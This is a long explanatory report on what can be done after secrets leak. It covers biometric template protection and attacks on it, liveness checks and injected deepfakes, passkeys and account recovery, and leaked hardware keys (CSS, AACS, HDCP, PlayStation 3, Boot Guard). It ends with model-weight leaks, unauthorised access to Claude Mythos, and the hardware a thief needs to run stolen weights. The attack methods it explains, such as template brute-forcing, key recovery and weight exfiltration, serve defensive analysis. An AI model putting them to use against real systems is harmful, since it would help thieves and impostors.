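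Most fuzzy extractors count differing bits, but modern face networks compare lists of ordinary numbers by straight-line distance. Prabhakar and colleagues knew of only two earlier designs with practical settings for that kind of distance. They showed that the helper data in such designs leaks information about the face, and they trained a network to exploit the leak. Their attack succeeded more than 60 percent of the time, compared with as little as 0.8 percent for an earlier attack. So the old designs had looked safe mainly because earlier attacks were weak. The researchers also proposed a replacement that withstood every attack they tried, and its security proof depends on an assumption about how unpredictable face templates are.

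PolyProtect, a keyed scheme for face templates, has a similar history. It takes five consecutive numbers from the template, raises each to a different power between 1 and 5, multiplies each result by a whole number between −50 and 50, and adds them up. The powers and multipliers form the key, which the original version chose at random for each person. *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026) reports that later work found an attacker who knew the key could sometimes use standard optimisation software to recover a very close approximation of the face template.

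The repair is to pick a random key, attack the resulting template, and discard the key if the attack succeeds. The test is strict because it counts the attack as successful even if the recovered template would pass only at a threshold that lets in one stranger in five. But passing this test shows only that the key resisted one particular attack, which is much weaker evidence than a proof because a better solver could still succeed.

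Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues also show how unlinkability can cause problems for an operator. They are developing a system for distributing humanitarian aid, and an aid agency may need to find people who have enrolled twice. If every enrolment has its own key, the agency cannot tell from the templates that two enrolments belong to the same person. The researchers found ways to choose a single key for everyone that still resists the attack, so the agency can compare protected templates with each other. However, replacing that key after a leak means making new templates for everybody, which requires either new scans or a store of unprotected templates.

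A system can also use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, to compare templates without decrypting and exposing them at each login. But *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) presents an attack on such systems that recovers the template almost perfectly using only a series of acceptances and refusals. The encryption is therefore not enough by itself, though a tight limit on failed attempts should make the attack much harder.

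### Why a protected template is still guessable

Even a perfectly designed scheme is limited by how often its matching accepts the wrong person. If a system wrongly accepts 1 stranger in 10,000, finding an acceptable face is about as hard as guessing a number between 1 and 10,000. Cryptographers measure unpredictability in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore gives about 13 bits (log₂ 10,000), and a rate of 1 in a million gives about 20. NIST requires the recovery codes that users save for a lost login device to contain at least 64 random bits.

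An attacker who has copied the protected templates, the helper data and any keys can therefore run other people's faces through the matching procedure on his own computer until one matches, without breaking the mathematics. *Deep Face Fuzzy Vault* (2021) explains, for a related scheme, that each attempt succeeds with a probability equal to the false match rate. It puts that scheme's security at roughly 20 to 22 bits on the harder of its two test collections. Both 2026 reconstruction papers trained on a collection of 70,000 face photographs that is free to download.

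| False match rate | Security in bits | Average number of faces to try | Chance that 70,000 random faces include a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | Practically certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 10,000 | 99.9 percent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 7 percent |

At a thousand comparisons a second, 10,000 attempts take ten seconds and a million take about 17 minutes. The matching face belongs to someone else but still opens the victim's account. With fuzzy commitment, a close enough face also reveals the secret codeword, and comparing that codeword with the stored string recovers the victim's original template bit for bit.

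An attacker who knows the victim's demographics needs to try fewer faces to find a false match. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that in US government tests of selfie matching, the median system's false match rate was about 11 times higher for pairs of people with similar demographics than for random pairs. At that ratio, a rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 900. Only one tested system, made by Paravision, kept its rate below 1 in 10,000 against similar-looking impostors.

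An attacker who tries one stranger's face after another is unlikely to get into a live system that counts attempts. NIST's rules allow at most 50 consecutive failures before the system must switch off biometric login, or 100 if it also has a liveness check that meets the guidelines. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, 50 strangers' faces have about a 0.5 percent chance of getting in. Once the stored data leaks, the attacker can test faces against it without limit. A designer can slow down each comparison, but even at one second each, 10,000 attempts take less than three hours. Mixing in a random key from the user's phone or card works far better, although the key then provides nearly all the security.

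### When the thief has the picture

Replacing the template does not help if the raw image leaked. The thief shows the photograph to the system, which distorts it with the new key just as it would the real face, and the result matches. This applies to the pictures in ClarityCheck's exposed folders and to the fingerprints from the US personnel office, since those were probably images.

Attackers can obtain most people's biometrics without a breach. NIST's guidelines state that "Biometric characteristics do not constitute secrets" because anyone can photograph a face, lift a fingerprint from an object or capture an iris with a good enough camera. NIST recognises template protection as a way to revoke a biometric but notes that few such products are available. It therefore allows agencies to use a biometric only in combination with a physical device, such as a phone or security key, and requires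 a non-biometric alternative for every user.

The remaining defences assume that the thief has the face and change what the verifier accepts.

### Liveness checks and their error rates

A liveness check is meant to distinguish a living person from a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. Active checks require the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive checks only analyse the picture. Both can accept a fake or reject a real person.

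The US Department of Homeland Security published its latest test of these products in March 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that 1 of the 12 passive systems and 3 of the 6 active ones met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. The successful passive system, again from Paravision, let through 1.7 percent of fakes, rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of real users, and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia Public Security let through 3.3 percent of fakes, rejected 4.8 percent of real users, and took 23 seconds. Another active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6 percent of real users, slightly more than the test allowed.

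The range of scores is as important as the best one. Only two of the other 11 passive systems came close to the minimum standard for stopping attacks. The department publishes results without vendors' names. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* noted about an earlier round of testing that this may make the results harder to interpret. A customer can identify a product only if its maker chooses to announce its score, and vendors with poor results have little reason to do so.

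NIST requires liveness checks for faces and recommends them for fingerprints and irises. It forbids agencies to use voice comparison. Its target is for fewer than 7 percent of impostor attacks to succeed. The 7 percent limit is 700 times the false match rate it allows for a random stranger, which is a fair indication of how much a copied face helps a thief. Repeated tries may not improve the thief's odds much, since a mask that fails once will probably fail again, but the thief can try a different mask.

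Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent reports from 2023 and 2026 that a printed photograph could get past face authentication on a large fraction of smartphones on the market.

### Injected video and deepfakes

An attacker can also bypass the camera with an injection attack, using a modified app or a program that imitates a camera to feed a prepared video straight into the checking software. If he has a photograph of the victim, he can use deepfake software to put the victim's face onto his own moving head, then blink or turn when prompted, which defeats simple active checks. Tests that hold fakes in front of a camera do not measure resistance to injection attacks, so a product with an excellent score on them may still be vulnerable.

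Software can look for traces of manipulation in the video, but deepfake makers can keep testing their work against the same software. Checking where the video came from is probably a more durable defence. Under NIST's 2025 guidelines, a verifier should assess the integrity of the sensor and the device around it, for example by recognising a known camera or checking signed information about the device. If a central server does the matching, it must authenticate the sensor or the device before capturing the face. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against the guidelines, has since published corresponding criteria, as Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports. But many people use ordinary computers and cheap phones that provide little information a verifier can check. A bank loses customers if it refuses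 these devices, but if it accepts them, an attacker can choose to use one.

Deepfakes can also fool people who recognise each other by sight. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company, transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. A better liveness check would not have helped, because no software was verifying the callers. A company can protect itself by requiring a second approval through a separate channel, such as a call to a number it already has on file, before it moves large sums.

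### Keeping the face on the phone

The most effective change is to stop sending face data to the verifier. NIST recommends comparing biometrics on the user's device, because attackers can do damage on a larger scale at a central server. A thief who breaks into a central database can copy millions of templates at once, but would have to steal templates stored on phones one phone at a time.

Passkeys, which are replacing passwords on many websites, let a user log in with a face or fingerprint without sending it to the website. When the user registers, the phone creates a pair of keys for that website. It keeps the private key and gives the website the public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. At each login, the website sends a new random number. The phone asks for a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, then signs the number with the private key. The website checks the signature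 with the public key.

Someone with a stolen photograph can't use it to log in with a passkey without the phone, and someone who copies the website's database finds only public keys. Imitation websites also fail, because the phone selects the key by the site's domain name. The face only unlocks the passkey on the phone, so if the phone goes missing, its owner can rotate the passkey by deleting it from the account and registering another. However, many passkeys synchronise between a person's devices through an online account, and a thief who takes over that account may get all of them.

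Local matching can only check whether the phone's owner is present. A border agency checking a traveller against a watch list has to compare the face with many others, and so does an aid agency looking for people who have enrolled twice. Central databases will therefore remain, and template protection is worth having for them despite its record.

### Fallback and account recovery

The strongest objection is that people lose their phones and need another way into their accounts. Even with an excellent login, an account is only as safe as the easiest way to regain access to it, and recovery often relies on data that thieves have already copied.

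NIST recognises four ways to recover an account. Users can use a recovery code saved at enrolment, receive a code by post, email, text message or phone call, have a trusted contact receive one, or prove their identity from scratch. For accounts at the middle of its three security levels, NIST requires two codes obtained in different ways, or one code plus another login method already linked to the account. A provider that checked the user's identity at enrolment may repeat that check instead.

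Repeating the identity check usually means photographing a driving licence and taking a selfie, and someone with a stolen licence scan and deepfake software is well prepared for both. The document check may be the weakest part. When the Department of Homeland Security tested seven document checkers, it found several highly ineffective and none robust, and only one met the security target, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Systems that match selfies to documents did better, with ten of 16 meeting every minimum standard, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. However, a good deepfake of the right person should also match the document.

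Account recovery also gives companies a reason to keep raw images. NIST lets a provider shorten a repeated identity check if it has kept a biometric sample or a good copy of the original documents. This is convenient for a customer who has lost a phone, but it creates another store of the kind of files that were offered for sale after the IDScan breach.

The fallback on the device can be just as weak. Most phones accept a PIN when face recognition fails, so a thief who watches someone type it and then steals the phone doesn't need the face. In January 2024 Apple introduced an optional iPhone setting to address this. When the phone is away from familiar places, the setting requires a face or fingerprint for certain sensitive actions and adds an hour's delay before changes such as a new account password.

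Delays and warnings are useful in online recovery too. NIST requires the provider to notify the account holder of every recovery, so the real owner can object, and it accepts that recovery may involve long waits. It also recommends that providers encourage people to register at least two ways of logging in. Someone with one passkey on a phone and another on a security key can lose the phone, cancel its passkey and log in with the key, without proving their identity to anyone. People with only one device still depend on the recovery process, and a provider that makes it strict enough to stop a well-equipped impostor will also lock some of them out permanently.

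## What happened when keys built into hardware leaked?

Someone who loses a phone can create a new passkey on the next one, but many other devices contain secrets that nobody can change after the device leaves the factory. Film studios and console makers have used such secrets since the 1990s, and attackers have repeatedly extracted and published them while millions of devices still relied on them. How much a company could do after a leak depended mostly on decisions its engineers had made years earlier.

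### Why nobody can change the key remotely

The contents of a chip's read-only memory are part of its physical layout, which the factory sets when it makes the chip. Other chips contain tiny fuses, and the factory permanently burns some of them to record a key. Manufacturers make these keys permanent on purpose, because if a software update could change the key that checks updates, an attacker might be able to change it too.

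A pressed disc is just as permanent, because the factory stamps the data into plastic. A film on the disc stays encrypted under the keys chosen when it was pressed. Many players also never go online. Cryptographers call such a device stateless, because it works only from the secrets it got at the factory and the data on the disc it is playing. Any instruction to refuse a stolen key has to reach the player on a new disc.

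### The DVD scrambling system

Studios launched film DVDs in the United States in 1997 with an encryption system called the Content Scramble System (CSS). *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) describes how each disc has a disc key and carries 409 encrypted copies of it, one for each player key. A player tries its own few keys until one works. In principle, a studio could cut off a leaked player key by leaving the copy encrypted with that key off new discs. But according to *Content Protection for Optical Media* (Independent Security Evaluators, 2005), every player of a given model had the same keys, so everyone who had bought that model would have been unable to play new films.

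In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew online worked out the algorithm and keys from a licensed player and used them to write DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Within weeks, the leaked keys hardly mattered, because Stevenson found a way to recover a disc's key without any player key. CSS keys are only 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and each disc carries a hash of its disc key so that a player can check its result. Flaws in the cipher cut the search for a key matching the hash to about 33 million steps, which a home computer of the time could do in less than 18 seconds. Revoking all 409 player keys would not have stopped this attack, since it used none of them.

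### Cutting off one player in a billion

The designers of AACS (Advanced Access Content System), which protects HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, assumed that player keys would leak. Each disc carries a block of data that a player uses with its own keys to recover the key to the film. If somebody publishes a player's keys, the licensing body, AACS LA, issues a new block for future discs that works with every other player's keys but not with the published ones.

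AACS excludes players using a method called subset difference, which Naor, Naor and Lotspiech published in 2001 in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*. It takes far less disc space than the obvious method, which gives each player its own key and puts a separate encrypted copy of the film key on the disc for every player that is still allowed. At 16 bytes a copy, a billion players would need 16 gigabytes, more than a single-layer HD DVD holds.

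Eight players, for example, can be arranged like the entrants in a knockout tournament, in pairs, then fours, then all eight. The method uses groups that contain every player under one branching point except those under a lower one. Each group has a key that all its members, and nobody else, can work out. The disc carries one encrypted copy of the film key for each group needed to cover the players still allowed.

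To shut out player 3, the disc needs one copy, for the group "all eight except player 3". Shutting out players 1 and 3 takes three copies: one for player 2, one for player 4, and one for the group "all eight except the first four". In general, shutting out r players takes at most 2r − 1 copies.

Each player belongs to many groups, 17 in this small tree and about four billion in a tree of a billion players. A player can't store a key for every group, so it calculates most of them. The designers choose a random number for the top of the whole tree and for the top of every smaller tree within it. A one-way function, which nobody can feasibly run backwards, turns the number at each branching point into numbers for the two points below. In the tree of eight, the number at player 6's position gives the key for "all eight except player 6".

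Player 3 receives the numbers for the points just off its path from the top: those for players 5 to 8, players 1 and 2, and player 4. From the first of these, it can calculate down to player 6's position and get that group's key. It can't calculate the number at its own position because it has no number for any point above it. So to revoke player 3, AACS LA encrypts the film key under the one key in that tree that every player except player 3 can calculate.

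Each player stores k numbers for each tree with k levels of branching. It also needs one key for discs that revoke nobody. With n players, each stores ((log n)² + log n)/2 + 1 keys in total, using base-2 logarithms. Eight players need 7 keys each. With 2³⁰ players, or about 1.07 billion, each needs (900 + 30)/2 + 1 = 466 keys, which take up roughly 7.5 kilobytes. The table compares this with complete subtree, a simpler method from the same paper in which each group is a whole branch with nobody left out.

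| Method, for about a billion players | Keys in each player | Encrypted copies on a disc that shuts out 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|
| Separate key for each player | 1 | About 1.07 billion |
| Complete subtree | 31 | About 20,000 at most |
| Subset difference | 466 | 1,999 at most |

In simulations, Naor and colleagues needed only about 1.25 copies per revoked player on average. They also calculated that the 3 megabytes set aside for revocation on a DVD Audio disc would be enough to revoke 250,000 devices with their system, compared with about 10,000 with the system then in use.

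Revocation can single out one player only if that player has its own keys. The AACS specification (AACS LA, 2019) lets a manufacturer give each device its own set of keys or put the same set in many devices. Revoking a shared set shuts out every device that uses it.

### The race over AACS keys in 2007

Attackers started decrypting individual discs in late 2006. Schneier (2007) reported in *More AACS Cracking* that in February 2007 an internet forum member called Arnezami published a group key that worked on every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale. One key was probably enough because no disc had yet revoked any player, so all the discs could use the same groups.

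Other keys came from programs that play discs on a PC, such as WinDVD. *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that AACS LA did not revoke these keys immediately because honest customers would have been unable to play new discs. Instead, in April it announced that it was expiring the keys and told customers to update their software, so that they would have new keys before the new discs reached the shops. The software makers also had to restructure their programs, because attackers could otherwise have extracted the new keys with the same analysis.

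AACS LA's contracts added another delay by requiring it to give manufacturers 90 days' notice before blocking their keys. The first discs that blocked the leaked keys were due out on May 22, about three months after the first player key appeared online. People who got copies early confirmed that the old keys failed. But according to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft, an Antiguan company, released a version of its copying software on May 17 that could copy those discs too. SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the leaked keys stopped working. AACS LA could identify that key and revoke it as well, but only after giving another 90 days' notice.

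In a 2005 evaluation of a proposed addition to AACS, Independent Security Evaluators had warned that revocation under AACS would protect only future titles. A disc already sold keeps its old block of data, so a leaked key will always open it. The firm also wrote that piracy does the most financial damage in the first few weeks after a film's release. A response that takes three months can't protect the films on sale when a key leaks, and an attacker with a spare key can copy the next batch too.

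Revoking keys was still useful. A published AACS key stopped working on new discs, so attackers had to keep finding others. How much the studios gained depended on how quickly attackers could extract a new key. Princeton CITP argued that if extraction took only a few weeks, AACS LA would be nearly as well off giving up.

### A master key for every television

HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection) encrypts video on the cable between a disc player and a television. Its designers included a revocation list of devices that others must refuse, but the way the licensing body generated device keys made the list useless.

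That body holds a secret table of numbers with 40 rows and 40 columns. Suppose the table had only three rows, (2, 5, 1), (4, 3, 7) and (6, 0, 8). A disc player's public key specifies two rows, say the first and second, and its private key is their sum, (6, 8, 8). A television's public key specifies two columns, say the second and third, and its private key is their sum, (6, 10, 8).

The devices exchange public keys when they connect. The player adds the second and third numbers of its private key, 8 + 8 = 16. The television adds the first and second numbers of its own, 6 + 10 = 16. They now share a number that they can use to encrypt the video, and someone who sees only the public keys can't calculate it.

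But private keys made by simple addition reveal the table. An attacker who extracts keys from three players might have (6, 8, 8), the sum of rows one and two, (8, 5, 9), the sum of rows one and three, and (10, 3, 15), the sum of rows two and three. Adding the first two keys and subtracting the third gives (4, 10, 2), which is twice row one. The attacker can find the other rows in the same way.

In 2001 Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that 40 suitable private keys were enough to recover the real table in seconds. In their simulations, a random set of 40 devices was suitable about 30 percent of the time, and a set of 50 almost always contained the keys an attacker needed. A licensed manufacturer could buy 10,000 pairs of keys for $16,000, so breaking open devices was unnecessary. The researchers recommended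 abandoning the system. The studios kept relying on it, and Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* found no sign that the warning had changed their plans.

In September 2010 somebody posted the HDCP master key table online. Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed within days that it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. The announcement of *The master key*, a 2024 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, attributes the leak to the speakers' own group, which says it derived the table from public sources and cheap hardware.

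Anyone with the table can choose a new public key and calculate the matching private key. A valid public key selects 20 of the 40 rows or columns, which gives about 138 billion possible keys, so a forger can replace any key that is blocked. Crosby and colleagues had also described a device that repeats back whatever public key it has just received. To block that device, a player would have to add its own key to the list of blocked keys. With AACS, by contrast, an attacker who extracts one player's keys cannot use them to create keys for a new player.

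*Reposted* (2012), a blog post on the security of HDCP version 2, explains that this replacement uses standard encryption and signed certificates. Extracting keys from any number of devices does not help an attacker forge a certificate for another one, so version 2's revocation list is useful again. People with older televisions have to buy new ones to benefit.

### The PlayStation 3 signing key

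A games console runs only programs that carry its maker's digital signature. As with a passkey, the console needs only the public key to check a signature, so the private key stays with the maker and attackers can't extract it from a console. But Sony leaked its private key through its signatures.

Sony signed PlayStation 3 programs using ECDSA, a method that requires a fresh secret random number for every signature. Grieu (2011) reported that Sony's software had used the same number repeatedly. In simplified form, a signature s satisfies the equation s × k = h + r × d, where k is the random number, h is a number calculated from the program, r is a public number that depends only on k, and d is the private key. One signature gives one equation with two unknowns, k and d. If the signer reuses k, a second signature gives another equation with the same two unknowns.

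Suppose r is 5 and two signed games give 12k = 1 + 5d and 15k = 10 + 5d. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3k = 9, so k is 3. Putting that into the first equation gives 36 = 1 + 5d, so d, the private key, is 7. Real signatures use remainders after division by an enormous number, but the steps are the same.

On December 29, 2010, a group called fail0verflow presented an attack on the PlayStation 3, of which Sony had sold more than 35 million (bushing, marcan and sven, *Console Hacking 2010*, 2010). Engadget reported that the private key the hackers obtained could let people sign their own programs (*Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?*, 2010). Within days, the American hacker George Hotz published one of the console's most important keys.

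Revoking a stolen signing key is harder when the verifier is a console the attacker owns. Sony sent out updates with new keys, but owners who wanted to run unofficial programs could decline them. Revoking the old key outright would also have blocked the games that honest owners had bought before the leak, since those were signed with it. A manufacturer can avoid this by giving the console a list of hashes of the genuine old programs and having it refuse anything else signed with the old key, but the list must be complete.

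### Start-up keys in PCs and newer consoles

Similar keys protect ordinary computers. On many PCs with Intel processors, a feature called Boot Guard checks the first software that runs at startup. The manufacturer burns a hash of its public key into fuses, and the machine starts only if the matching private key signed that software.

In 2023 criminals stole data from the Taiwanese manufacturer MSI, including private keys for Boot Guard, and published it when the company didn't pay a ransom. According to slides from the security conference RSAC (2025), the leak affected more than 100 MSI models. The slides also describe a leaked Intel key, more powerful than the Boot Guard keys, that researchers found on devices from HP, Lenovo and three other companies. In March 2025 a researcher reported a possible leak of Boot Guard keys from Clevo, which makes laptops that other companies sell under their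 own names.

MSI can't change the fuses in computers it has already sold. An attacker with the leaked key still needs physical access or control of the operating system to write malicious start-up software to the machine, so other defences remain useful. But once that software is installed, Boot Guard will accept it as genuine, and reinstalling the operating system won't remove it.

A case known as PKfail was easier to repair. In July 2024 the security company Binarly disclosed that hundreds of computer models had shipped with a test key as the top-level key for Secure Boot, which checks the operating system's start-up code. The key's private half had leaked, and its certificate was labelled "DO NOT TRUST". PC makers keep this key in rewritable memory, so they could replace it with a firmware update, though some owners may not have installed it.

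Around the end of 2025, websites reported that start-up keys for the PlayStation 5 had leaked. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* explains that the keys are burned into the processor, so Sony could change them only in consoles it had not yet made. This leak is less certain than the MSI one because Tom's Hardware and TechSpot both relied on the same blog. Even if the keys are genuine, they would not unlock the console by themselves, but they would let attackers decrypt the start-up code and look for flaws in it.

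### What manufacturers can still do

Putting a new key in later hardware protects those units, but not the ones already in people's homes. For consoles, online checks are more useful. Sony required PlayStation 3 owners to install the latest update to use its network, and in February 2011 it threatened to ban people who ran pirated software. Owners could decline the update and play offline, but they lost access to multiplayer games and the online shop. Manufacturers can't put the same pressure on owners of Blu-ray players that never need the internet.

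Courts have controlled companies more effectively than they have stopped leaked material from spreading. In January 2000 the studios sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, for posting DeCSS on its website, and won an order against him that August. By then hundreds of other sites claimed to offer the program. In 2007 AACS LA demanded that websites remove its leaked key, which led people to repost it in greater numbers. Sony sued Hotz in January 2011 and settled that April. Hotz agreed to stay away from Sony's products, but the keys remained public.

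After the HDCP master key leaked, TechSpot reported that Intel expected several hundred licensed manufacturers to go on using the system, and that it pointed to US copyright law as a remedy against anyone who sold a device to defeat it. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* also expected mainstream manufacturers to keep their licences, and described HDCP as more a way of shaping the electronics market than a security system. A big electronics company has too much to lose from a lawsuit to sell an unlicensed player, even if the keys are on the internet. The studios likewise kept selling DVDs with CSS long after DeCSS broke it, so a broken system could still control what shops sold, even though it could not stop someone copying a film at home.

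Otherwise, a manufacturer can wait for people to replace their devices. This takes a long time with televisions and disc players, and it does not protect material that somebody has already decrypted.

### Preparing for the leak

The AACS designers could respond in 2007 because, before anyone had stolen a key, they had reserved space on every disc for revocation data and built players that could use it. They could not have added those features to players already sold. Their experience also shows that contracts need as much preparation as mathematics, since a 90-day notice period slowed an efficient revocation scheme. A developer who sold AI model weights encrypted under a key in the customer's hardware would face the same limits, because revoking that key would protect only later versions.

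A more basic requirement, illustrated by HDCP, is that keys taken from some devices must not reveal how to make keys for others. Revocation is also much less disruptive when each device has its own keys, because the manufacturer can cut off one pirate without disabling every device of the same model. Even then, revocation fails if attackers can buy another device and extract its keys the same way.

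Designs that use fuses can also allow for a leaked key. Some chips for industrial and car electronics have room for the hashes of four public keys, along with extra fuses that permanently cancel up to three of them. If one private key leaks, the manufacturer signs its next update with another and has the device burn the fuse that cancels the first. This works only if the device receives the update before an attacker reaches it, and if the manufacturer has kept the four private keys in separate places so that one break-in doesn't expose them all.

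## Have model weights leaked, and what can be done about the copies?

Leaked model weights have no built-in limit on their use, unlike a leaked Blu-ray key, which works only on discs that still accept it. Between 2022 and 2024, outsiders got hold of the weights of at least four well-known models, and only one of those cases is known to have been a break-in.

### Four leaks between 2022 and 2024

On October 6, 2022, an intruder got into the code repositories of Anlatan, the developer of NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and generating pictures. The intruder copied the source code and weights of the picture generator, which Anlatan had launched days earlier and had made by training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on anime artwork. The files soon appeared on BitTorrent, where everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central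 server to shut down. Hobbyists blended the stolen weights with those of other models by averaging the numbers. A blended model no longer matches the stolen file, so a website that searches for exact copies will miss it.

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, someone posted a torrent of the files on the internet forum 4chan on March 3. An engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared them with the official version and found that they matched. Meta would not discuss where the files came from but acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Futurism thought the source was most likely somebody with approved access. CyberScoop reported that the model was easy to download from several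 torrents, and that someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Predictions at the time ranged from a flood of personalised spam to a breakthrough for independent researchers. Researchers did start building on LLaMA within weeks. Nobody has publicly traced a serious crime to the leaked files, although the victim of a fraudulent email can rarely tell which model wrote it. Approved copies could also be misused. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a LLaMA chatbot that people prompted into producing hate speech, and the chatbot's creator said he had downloaded the model legitimately. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of the leak from those of Meta's own decisions.

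The third case began in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral sold only through an API. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2, and that the copy carried a watermark. He suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, but did not demand the copy's removal.

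In July 2024, a torrent of roughly 800 gigabytes appeared that reportedly contained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta published the model a day later, so the early copy made little practical difference.

### Did anyone steal the weights?

In a study of how to protect model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) wrote that there was "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly, citing news reports about LLaMA and miqu. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts writes for governments, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

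Both statements can be true because weights can leak without being stolen. Whoever released LLaMA probably had Meta's permission to hold the files but not to share them, and the same goes for the employee who uploaded miqu. NovelAI's weights were stolen in a break-in, but they belonged to a specialised picture generator, and the Safety Report is about general-purpose AI. Whether weights were stolen or shared by someone allowed to hold them doesn't change what a copy can do, but it matters to a developer trying to prevent the next leak, because better defences against hackers do little about a customer's employee who already has the files.

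In the Fireworks intrusions of October 2026, thieves took incomplete model weights. Greig reports that the intruders were a well-known criminal group seeking money, and according to 杨 they were after access tokens that they could resell. They may have taken the weights incidentally. The weights belonged to Fireworks' customers, not to a leading AI developer.

The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) summarises reports that Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of using networks of accounts to extract the abilities of its Claude model. That would be distillation, in which one company trains its own model on another model's answers without copying the weights. No foreign government is publicly known to have stolen a leading developer's weights, but one that had would want to keep it secret.

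### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026, a group of outsiders used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, apparently without having its weights. Anthropic had limited the model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their systems before a wider release. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it.

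*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training company Mercor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

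There is no report that the group copied the model, although the article is headlined as a leak. The group sent its requests to a server that could refuse them, so Anthropic could end the access by withdrawing the contractor's permissions and changing the model's location, much as Fireworks cancelled its stolen credentials. If the group had copied the weights, it could have kept using the model indefinitely.

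A company can cut off an intruder only after someone notices the intrusion. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, though it had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, argued that if people from an online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no direct evidence, but his reasoning is plausible, since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

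### The hardware a thief needs

RAND lists only two requirements for using stolen weights, which are the model's architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is the design that determines how the weights fit together, and the thief may be able to work it out from the files.

Suppose a thief copies a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. This is the widely reported but unconfirmed size of OpenAI's GPT-4. At two bytes per parameter, the files take up 3.6 terabytes. To answer at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the thief needs 26 of them.

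In practice, 26 accelerators would be slightly too few, because they would leave only 66 gigabytes spare and the model also needs memory for each conversation. Data centres usually install these chips in servers of eight, so a thief would probably use four servers, with 32 accelerators and about 900 gigabytes of spare memory. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour for each accelerator, they would cost $96 an hour, or about $70,000 a month.

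The thief can also shrink the model by rounding each parameter to a less precise number, usually with a modest loss of quality. At half a byte per parameter, the whole model fits into a single server of eight, for about $17,500 a month. For comparison, the table includes Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the model's weights in 2026.

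| Model | Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | 141-gigabyte accelerators needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, largest version (65 billion parameters) | 2 | 130 gigabytes | 1 |
| Example model (1.8 trillion) | 2 | 3.6 terabytes | 26 |
| Example model, rounded | 0.5 | 0.9 terabytes | 7 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 2 | 5.6 terabytes | 40 |
| Kimi K3, rounded | 0.5 | 1.4 terabytes | 10 |

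These sums are small beside the cost of training. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words.

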